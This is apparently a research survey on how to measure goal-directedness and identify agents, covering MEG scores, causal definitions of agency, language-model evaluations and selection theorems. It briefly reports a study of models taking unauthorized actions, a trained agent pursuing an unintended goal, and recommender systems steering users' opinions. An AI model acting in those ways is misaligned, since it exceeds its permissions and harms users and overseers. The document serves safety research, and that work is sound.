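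If the decisions have no causal influence on the utility, MEG is 0, because every policy has the same expected utility and so the family contains only random action. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that in a maze without cheese all paths are equally good, so any mouse would count as seeking cheese. They acknowledge that this result gives such a mouse a score of 0, but reply that every behaviour is then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but every behaviour scores 0, which seems right. In another of their examples, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. The mouse influences where it goes, so the result may not apply, but the score is still 0 because every policy has the same expected utility.

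### When nobody knows the goal

An auditor often won't know which utility function to test. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues use the highest score achieved by any utility function in a chosen class. One way to specify the class is to name some target variables and include every utility function over them. If the target is whether the robot earns a point, rescaling leaves only three cases to check: utility is higher with the point, higher without it, or the same either way.

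Another theorem relates nearer targets to more distant ones. Suppose a system's decisions are independent of some later variables T once we know the variables S. Then the system's MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T. To prove this, take any utility function over T and define a new one over S by giving each value of S the expected utility of T given that value. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so they have the same family of models. If an agent's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, an auditor can therefore find evidence of a goal about next week by measuring MEG for tomorrow's state.

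The independence condition is easy to violate. A robot that always presses the lit button has a MEG of 1 bit for points and 0 for the position of its hand, even though the hand moves before the point arrives. The hand ends up on each side half the time, so no utility function over hand positions predicts the robot's choices better than chance. The theorem does not apply because the light affects both the decision and which button earns the point.

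A badly chosen target can also make the score meaningless. The robot that always presses left scores 0 when the target is points, but 1 bit when the target is its own action, because some utility function prefers pressing left. If the target includes everything a system observes and does, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the system's actions out of the target. They note that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would tell us little.

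Leaving actions out of the utility function does not always solve the triviality problem. If each move on a grid has a predictable effect, the sequence of positions reveals the moves, so a utility function over whole sequences can rationalize any deterministic policy, including that of a robot that twitches forever. The experiments with MEG avoid this by using utility functions that score one position at a time. The method therefore avoids the problem only if the observer limits the candidate goals in advance.

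### Algorithms and experiments

MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the utility function is known, the algorithm picks a value of β and works backwards from the last step, giving each action a "soft value", which is the immediate utility plus the expected value of the next state. The value of a state is (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × soft value), summed over the actions available there. The model then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × soft value). The algorithm raises β if the real system's expected utility is higher than the model's, and reduces β if the system's is lower. Prediction accuracy has a single peak in β, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse answer. The algorithm needs to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour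 are not enough.

The search stops when the model's expected utility matches the system's. So when the utility function is known, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility, and above chance it always rises with performance. In that case MEG measures performance on a new scale, which accounts for how hard it would be to do as well by luck.

If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can miss the best parameters, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

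The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The goal square gives 10 points, a cliff square takes away 10, and any other square takes away 1. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one extra square towards the cliff. The table gives scores in natural-log units, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

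| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for a learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random on 10% of steps | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random on 30% of steps | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random on 50% of steps | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random on 90% of steps | 0.008 | 0.091 |

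The score drops from 37.8 to 2.4 even though the policy still makes the best move at least 90% of the time, probably because of the cliff. MEG's models rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but this policy is as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. Its falls probably lose so much reward that a more random policy that took more care near the cliff would do equally well. Orseau and colleagues' agents, which make all mistakes at the same rate, would fit this policy better. So MEG also assumes something about how agents make mistakes, even though it starts from the idea of assuming as little as possible.

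Widening the goal mostly lowers the score for the true reward, because more policies then do well. The score for the learned utility function stays high. The optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. With four goal squares, that utility function scores 35.4 and the true reward scores 18.9. The high score is reasonable evidence that the policy has a goal, but an auditor would be wrong to take the best-scoring utility function as the policy's actual objective.

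### What else changes the score

MEG also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. For example, in its training mazes, the maze agent gets the same score for seeking doors as for seeking red things. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might help, as in causal methods for discovering agents, but leave this to future work.

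False beliefs are another problem, because the models in the family are based on an accurate description of the environment. The Hugging Face agents were wrong about how the scorer worked, so their MEG for marks, measured against the real scorer, might be low however strongly they aimed for marks.

Rajcic and Søgaard's better objections are about how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want cheese in general, that particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. If these goals always coincide in the maze, they all get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, where each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. They argue that modelling such mutual influence quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a modelling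 framework fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also acknowledges that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right variable. But two observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the environment will get the same number. MEG is less objective than a measurement of weight because it depends on those choices, but an auditor can publish them for others to challenge.

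### Tests on language models

When the goal is known, MEG cannot distinguish a weak system doing its best from a strong one that is slacking, because it depends only on performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make a similar criticism of earlier measures, including MEG, which Everitt had helped to develop. They define goal-directedness as the share of its capabilities that a system uses:

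GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

Suppose the robot that succeeds 90% of the time can see the light perfectly. Random pressing succeeds half the time, so its GD is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If its eyesight is so poor that 90% is the best it can do, its GD is 1. Its MEG is 0.53 bits in both cases. A robot with perfect eyesight that always presses the unlit button has a GD of −1 but a MEG of 1 bit.

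To estimate a model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the full task as it had here. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia.

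They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the models still fell well short of full goal-directedness. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model.

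It is less clear what this measure captures. A model might score lower because developers trained it to finish promptly, in which case it is pursuing another goal rather than lacking one. It might also be worse at combining skills than at using them separately, although Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general plan. Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt, whereas the worry about mesa-optimizers is that a model has a different goal that nobody gave it.

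*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for goals inside a model as well as in its behaviour. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. It made an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If we treat the choice of path as a single decision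 between two options, a 67% preference for the key has a MEG of about 0.09 bits, so MEG could register this as a weak extra goal.

The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. The reconstruction got about 70% of the squares right and placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal, a distinction MEG does not capture.

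That evidence is weaker than it looks. Often two of the four possible moves are optimal, so some bad moves will look optimal on a mistaken map by coincidence. Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed grids slightly less well than the real ones. Changing the activations in a single layer, at the positions tested, also failed to change the model's moves, so the study does not show that the model uses the information the small network extracts. The study cites MEG but does not report a value for it, and mainly compares the model with an optimal policy. MEG would compare the model with policies at every level of skill, and could feasibly be computed on grids this small.

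Other tests measure preferences that the prompt doesn't specify. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted utilities to the choices. These utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. If the utilities worked as goals, the models should have written better texts for outcomes they ranked highly. But judges preferred those texts only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

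The models could write better when asked: judges preferred what they wrote 77% of the time when the prompt explicitly appealed for effort. Models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so promised consequences can affect their work. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may already have been doing their best. Still, a utility function that predicted one kind of decision very well was no use for predicting another kind. This would be an equally serious problem for MEG, which scores one chosen set of decisions.

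Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied what makes models take unauthorized actions. They tested 23 models in 11 environments and varied 12 features of those environments, of which six should matter to an agent acting strategically and six should not. The two kinds of feature explained the behaviour about equally well, and strategic features did not become more influential in more capable models. A high rate of unauthorized behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a strategic goal by itself. The study measures how behaviour changes with the environment, which a MEG score from a single environment cannot show. It does not score any particular utility function, so it is not a measurement of MEG either.

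## Can agents be defined by cause and effect?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Unlike a MEG score, which is based on observing a system in one environment, this definition depends on what the system would do if the environment worked differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

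This definition avoids the triviality objection. A robot that twitches forever maximizes some utility function, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would keep twitching whatever its twitches led to. The definition also works for systems with very few possible actions, since even a single choice between left and right can change when its consequences change. Such systems give Orseau and colleagues' method little behaviour to analyse.

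### Mechanised causal graphs

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary causal model of this example has three variables, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to its utility.

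If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The ordinary model cannot represent this response because its arrows run only from the choice to the cheese.

A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, whose value is the rule that sets the ordinary one. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for its utility is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. An arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy means the policy changes when the cheese's usual location changes. Arrows between mechanisms can form loops, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*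 (2024) points out. For example, each player's strategy in a game may depend on the other's.

The graph lets an experimenter intervene on either an ordinary variable or a mechanism. Picking up the mouse and putting it in the left square changes an ordinary variable after the mouse has settled on a policy, so the mouse cannot adapt. If the experimenter changes a mechanism, the mouse can take this into account. In practice, the experimenter could change a mechanism by moving the cheese in every round of a repeated game, then measure the new policy once the mouse's behaviour has settled.

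### How the algorithm finds agents

The algorithm starts by looking for arrows. To check for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables and changes the first. If the distribution of the second changes for any setting of the others, there is an arrow. With twenty binary variables, ruling out a single arrow can mean trying 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) settings of the other variables. A change that is too small can also fail to reveal an arrow. If the chance of cheese on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55% of the time, so even a perfectly rational mouse won't change its policy.

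In the mouse's graph, both the ice and the cheese mechanisms have arrows to the policy. But the mouse cares about the ice only because it affects the chance of getting cheese. To separate what an agent values for its own sake from what is merely useful to it, the algorithm uses interventions that make a variable ignore its direct causes. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

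- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when V no longer affects anything else.

If the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from the ice mechanism is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese mechanism meets the first condition because utility doesn't affect anything else in this model. To check the second condition, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese either, so this arrow is terminal.

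The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. If there are no terminal arrows, there are no agents, and the result is an ordinary causal model.

These labels don't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, since both would produce the same arrows, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

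### The correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct causal structure, decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities in a way that links them all into one group, and no two agents share a utility variable.
- Whatever the intervention, every agent makes the best decision in every situation, given what the other agents do.
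- When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses among them in the same order of preference.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- Experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic rule based on its direct causes, in a way that the agents are aware of.

In the proof, the experimenter sets an agent's utility to 1 if it chooses right and 0 if it chooses left. The agent will choose right, and it will switch to left if the experimenter reverses the rule, so the algorithm finds an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the agent's policy. If the experimenter then removes all effects of the choice, every policy is equally good, and the fixed order of preference stops the agent from switching, so the arrow is terminal. A variable that the agent does not value for its own sake cannot change the agent's expected utility once its effects are gone,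 so no terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.

If a system meets all five assumptions, the algorithm finds every agent in it and doesn't mistake anything else for one. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the algorithm still finds every decision but may wrongly label other variables as decisions. The algorithm draws an arrow for any difference between two distributions, however small, so a mouse that adapts slightly gets the same label as one that adapts perfectly.

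### Is a thermostat an agent?

Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees. We can model this with three variables: whether the thermostat switches the heater on, the resulting temperature, and whether people in the room are comfortable. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead, it makes a cold room colder. To keep people comfortable, it would have to switch on the air conditioner when the room is too warm. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same after the rewiring, so no mechanism arrow enters the rule and the thermostat is not an agent.

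The result changes if we include the designer. A designer who knew that the output would run an air conditioner would have built a thermostat with the opposite rule. Arrows now run to the thermostat's rule from the wiring and from the temperatures people find comfortable. The arrow from comfort is terminal, because it disappears only when the thermostat's calls for heat stop affecting the temperature. The arrow from the wiring isn't terminal, because it disappears if comfort no longer depends on temperature. The algorithm therefore labels the call for heat a decision and comfort a utility. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not.

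They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the policy and its training process together are. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This is a problem for studying mesa-optimization. If we retrain the maze agent with a reward for reaching something else, it will learn to go there, so the algorithm labels the reward a utility. But the concern was the trained network, which pursues red things instead of doors. If the network no longer adapts, it isn't an agent on its own under this definition, and the algorithm's output doesn't include its mistaken goal.

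Language models are harder to classify. A model's parameters may stay fixed while it works, but it can still change its approach when a command starts doing something different. Its policy never changes if "policy" means the complete rule that maps all its input so far to its next action, but it does change if "policy" means how the model acts after it has had time to learn about its surroundings. Under the second definition, the model may be an agent.

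In the comments on the *Discovering Agents* forum post, Ryan Carey objects that the definition needs a way to tell which parts of a physical system are policies, and asks whether a spinal reflex counts as one. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. Everitt would like to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This seems to be the distinction safety researchers need, but Everitt describes these ideas as half-developed.

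Everitt also points to an appendix that derives mechanism arrows from a repeated game. In one round, a gambler pulls an arm of a slot machine and sees the payout, which affects the gambler's policy in the next round. If we leave out the first round's pull and payout and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, we get an arrow from the machine's payout rule to the gambler's policy. This derivation works when a system plays similar rounds and learns between them. It's less clear what the rounds would be for an ant that fights once to defend its nest.

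### Correcting earlier causal models

Kenton and colleagues use their method to find mistakes in earlier safety analyses. One concerns content recommendation systems, which might push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks. In their causal diagram, the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions.

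But developers often build the user model from past data about how people responded to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The mechanised graph shows this as a path from the way recommendations affect users to the system's policy. The system is therefore influencing users in a goal-directed way, by Kenton and colleagues' definition. They note that the original diagram was probably meant for a different kind of user model, but it fits both kinds. They conclude that such diagrams reliably show incentives only if no mechanism arrows enter variables other than decisions.

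Another example is actor-critic learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that divides a system in two. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose the action with the highest prediction. The algorithm finds two agents, because the actor's policy responds to the critic's predictions, which in turn respond to how actions affect reward. Applying an analysis designed for a single agent is therefore a mistake. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent can seem reasonable, but the critic's only objective is accurate prediction, so the diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, which is wrong in practice.

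The method can also clarify what an agent knows. In an earlier model of a system whose actions a human may override, one arrow could be read to mean that the system sees each override before it acts. The mechanised graph instead shows that the system's policy responds to the general rule for overrides.

The method fails on some ordinary cases that violate the first assumption. When a human and a robot share a utility, the method treats them as a single agent. When one agent's choice affects another agent's utility but not its own, the method can miss the first agent. Kenton and colleagues consider the mechanised graphs correct in both cases and attribute the errors to the labelling step.

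### Does agency depend on the observer's choices?

Whether the thermostat counted as an agent depended on whether we included its designer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency in general depends on choices like this. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

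There are often several reasonable ways to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. For example, a person's stick could be part of either. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use, a point that Abel and colleagues take from Kenton and colleagues. To say whether it has a goal, we need some way to exclude meaningless goals, such as a rock's goal of rolling downhill. A system that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. This choice also determines whether a thermostat, considered apart from its designer, is adaptive.

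Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical, and they don't define reference frames rigorously or prove that agency depends on them. But Kenton and colleagues give a clear example of the dependence on variables. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. The labels depend on which of these three variables the model includes.

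| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | neither | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | not included | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | not included |

These results do not contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism depends on whether the model includes the blueprint. If it does, the mechanism is the way a factory turns blueprints into thermometers. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is whatever determines which thermometer gets built, including the designer's choice.

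A definition can be relative and still exact. The speed of a train depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose a reference point, it has only one correct value. Similarly, the theorem gives only one correct set of labels for a given set of variables if its assumptions hold. The paper's journal abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, states that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

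An exact definition of an agent can still be too broad to identify which systems have goals. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent, relative to a set of actions and a set of observations, as any function from histories to probabilities for the next action. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Kenton and colleagues restrict the choice to variables that people can measure and change, and that do not logically constrain one another. Our question narrows it further. We should leave the designer out if we want to know whether a thermostat will work with new wiring, but include the designer if we want to know why it has the rule it has. A way to compare verdicts from different frames would still help, just as physicists can convert speeds between reference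 frames.

### Agents made of other agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides part of such a method. It defines an agent as a mechanism variable that responds rationally to some utility function, which usually means that it gives a best policy for every setting of the other mechanisms. A constant utility function makes every policy equally good, so everything is an agent in this sense. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings. This excludes the rock, but not a mechanism that changes for no purpose, because a constant utility function still fits it. Kenton and colleagues' test is stricter here, since it counts a response only if the response stops when it can no longer affect anything.

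Jørgensen and colleagues' main contribution is a way to relate a detailed model to a simpler one. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention. They prove that the two-agent model of actor-critic learning has a valid abstraction with a single agent, whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested this single-agent model without justifying it. Both models can therefore be correct, at different levels of detail.

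Another result limits when agency can appear in a simplified model. Suppose a variable in that model combines several variables from the detailed model whose mechanisms never respond to anything. The combined variable is then at most a trivial agent, provided that the simplification preserves all distinctions between its direct causes and that every intervention on the simplified model's mechanisms corresponds to one on the detailed model's.

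Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with its own utility function. When countries used the median vote, these predictions had an average error of 0.142, compared with 1.248 for assuming that nothing had changed. Under a system designed to make honest voting worthwhile, the errors were 0.062 and 1.254. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions that treated countries as agents were about 9% worse than assuming no change. Whether treating a group as one agent gives good predictions can therefore depend on how its members make decisions.

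### Active-inference measures

Other researchers start from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In Levine's summary, the theory represents a goal as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive, and the agent acts to make those observations more likely. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency as the capacity for actions that are based on a system's own beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and can be explained by tracing them back to those internal states.

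One proposal is to measure agency by empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information between an agent's next action and what it observes afterwards. For example, suppose an agent in a maze can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows which side has cheese and which gives a shock. The agent can't leave either side after entering it. Before the agent sees the cue, left and right have the same expected results, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it goes left or right first, its empowerment falls to 0.

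In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) defines an agent as a system that sustains itself by balancing empowerment and curiosity. Kapelko proposes measuring how far a system's reward function is from that of an ideal agent, but concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

Empowerment measures how much control a system has, not whether it has a goal. The agent in the maze wants cheese throughout, but its empowerment rises when it visits the cue and drops to zero when it reaches the cheese. Wilson and colleagues also consider a version that counts only the actions an agent would choose given its preferences. An agent that loves cheese would always score zero on this version, because there is only ever one action it would choose. Empowerment also depends on the choice of variables. A standard software version of the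 same maze records position, reward and context separately, giving 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to different observations even at the start, so the agent has maximum empowerment before it has learned anything.

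## What can be proved about systems that reliably achieve goals?

Some theorems about agents assume that a system reliably achieves a given goal under many conditions, and show what else must be true of the system. They do not need a definition of goal-directedness. Researchers call them selection theorems because they describe the systems we get if we select for competence.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state. Such a function could prescribe the same action in every state, so the theorem doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often quote it as proof of that. Richens and Everitt (2024) make this point in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, and prove a stronger result about agents that keep succeeding when their environment changes.

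### The causal model theorem

The theorem is about a single decision in a causal model. The agent may observe some of the environment's variables, then it acts, and a known utility function scores the result. Experimenters change the environment through local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to a variable's value, such as setting it to a constant or swapping yes and no. They can also hide observations from the agent, or choose between interventions at random with whatever probabilities they like. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force and responds with a policy. There are two conditions:

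- The decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. Weather forecasts meet this condition, but steering a car does not.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single policy is best whatever they are.

For almost all causal models that meet these conditions, if an agent has regret of at most δ under every local intervention and every mixture of them, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the utility. Each conditional probability in the recovered model is within γ(δ) of the true one, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If δ is 0, the policies determine every arrow and probability exactly.

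"Almost all" means that if we drew the model's probabilities and utilities from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. In one exception, a variable affects the spread of another but not its average, and expected utility depends only on the average. The agent can ignore the first variable, so we can learn nothing about that variable from the agent's policies.

### Reading a model off a doctor's choices

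Levine explains the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. As a numerical example, suppose a doctor can give drug A or drug B, and utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Drug A cures 90% of patients who have a certain hidden condition and 10% of those who don't. We don't know these figures, but the doctor always picks the better drug. Whether each drug would work in a given patient is settled before the doctor chooses, so the first condition holds.

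We first arrange for drug B to work in 50% of patients, and give patients the hidden condition with probability α. The doctor prescribes B when α is below 0.5 and A when it is above. At α = 0.5 the drugs must be equally good, so 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5, where a is drug A's cure rate with the condition and b is its cure rate without it. We need a second equation to find a and b, so we repeat the experiment with drug B working in 30% of patients. The doctor now switches at α = 0.25, which gives 0.25a + 0.75b = 0.3. The solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Because we set the condition ourselves, the difference between a and b also shows that the condition influences whether drug A works, and is not merely correlated with it.

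We can then work out how common the condition is by leaving it at its natural frequency h and varying drug B's cure rate instead. The doctor switches when that rate reaches 34%, so 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.34, and h = 0.3. This means 30% of patients have the condition, though the doctor never observed it in any of them. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes.

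We learn less from an imperfect doctor's choices. If every patient has the condition and we vary drug B's cure rate, a perfect doctor switches drugs at 90%. A doctor whose regret is up to 0.04 may prescribe either drug while B's rate is between 86% and 94%, so our estimate of a could be wrong by 0.04. If the condition changed drug A's cure rate by only a few percentage points, this doctor could ignore the condition, and the recovered model might leave out that arrow.

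### How many choices would we have to observe?

So far we have assumed that we know the doctor's exact policy under every intervention, but in practice we would see only individual choices. In September 2026 Levine posed an open problem about how many experiments are needed to determine the arrows and estimate the probabilities to within a chosen error, if all variables are binary and each experiment reveals one action sampled from the policy. Levine also asked how that number depends on the agent's regret.

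The switching point is easy to find if the doctor is perfect and there is only one such point. Richens and Everitt's algorithm tries random mixtures and counts how often the agent makes each choice, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely many tries. With 100 tries, the typical error is about 5 percentage points if the switching point is in the middle of the range. Halving the range after each choice would be much faster, locating the point to within 0.1 percentage points in ten choices.

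With an imperfect doctor, a single choice can mislead us. If the drugs cure 90% and 50% of patients, a doctor with a regret of 0.04 may give the worse drug 10% of the time. Errors can also grow as we work backwards. We calculated h by dividing by a − b, which was 0.8, so an error of 0.01 in the switching point changes h by only about 0.01. If a − b were 0.05, the same error would change h by 0.2, so any answer to Levine's question must depend on how strong the causal effects are. More experiments cannot remove the uncertainty from the doctor's regret. Levine suggests starting with two-variable models, where one can compute exactly which models fit the observed behaviour.

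### Does the agent contain the model?

Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can work out a causal model from the agent's policies. Their proof does not show that the agent represents this model internally and consults it when deciding. We would recover the same model from a doctor who knew no medicine and followed a printed sheet of switching points. A trained network must hold the information somehow, because it computes the policy, but the theorem does not show that the information is in one place or in a form that anyone could recognize.

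A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls the term "world model" in the paper's title misleading for this reason. It adds that the recovered model is always expressed in the variables the observer chose, which may not be the agent's own concepts. The dispute is partly about words, since "world model" has many meanings and even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and Everitt's title is correct in that weak sense. Evidence for the stronger sense has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match.

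Another objection in the LessWrong post is that real agents have to notice changes through their senses, whereas these agents are told of each intervention. One of the paper's authors replies in the comments that adapting without being told is harder, so the theorem covers any agent that can do it. That is right, but many agents cannot adapt without being told. Our doctor, for example, sees no test results and so could not know that we had changed drug B's cure rate.

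The first condition excludes most robots and software agents, because their actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends it.

We also cannot learn a system's goal from its causal model. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility function over the same variables, so the model we extracted from the doctor would be just as useful to someone trying to poison the patient. We must know the goal before using the method, and we cannot infer it from behaviour alone without assumptions about how rational the agent is.

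### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for an agent that pursues many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repairs or to find an engineer. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

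Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If n is more than 1, the agent's policy determines each such P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If P is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals reveals P to within 0.1, and one that can handle 5,001 reveals it to within 0.01. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success reveals P to within 0.1 if it can handle 501 sub-goals.

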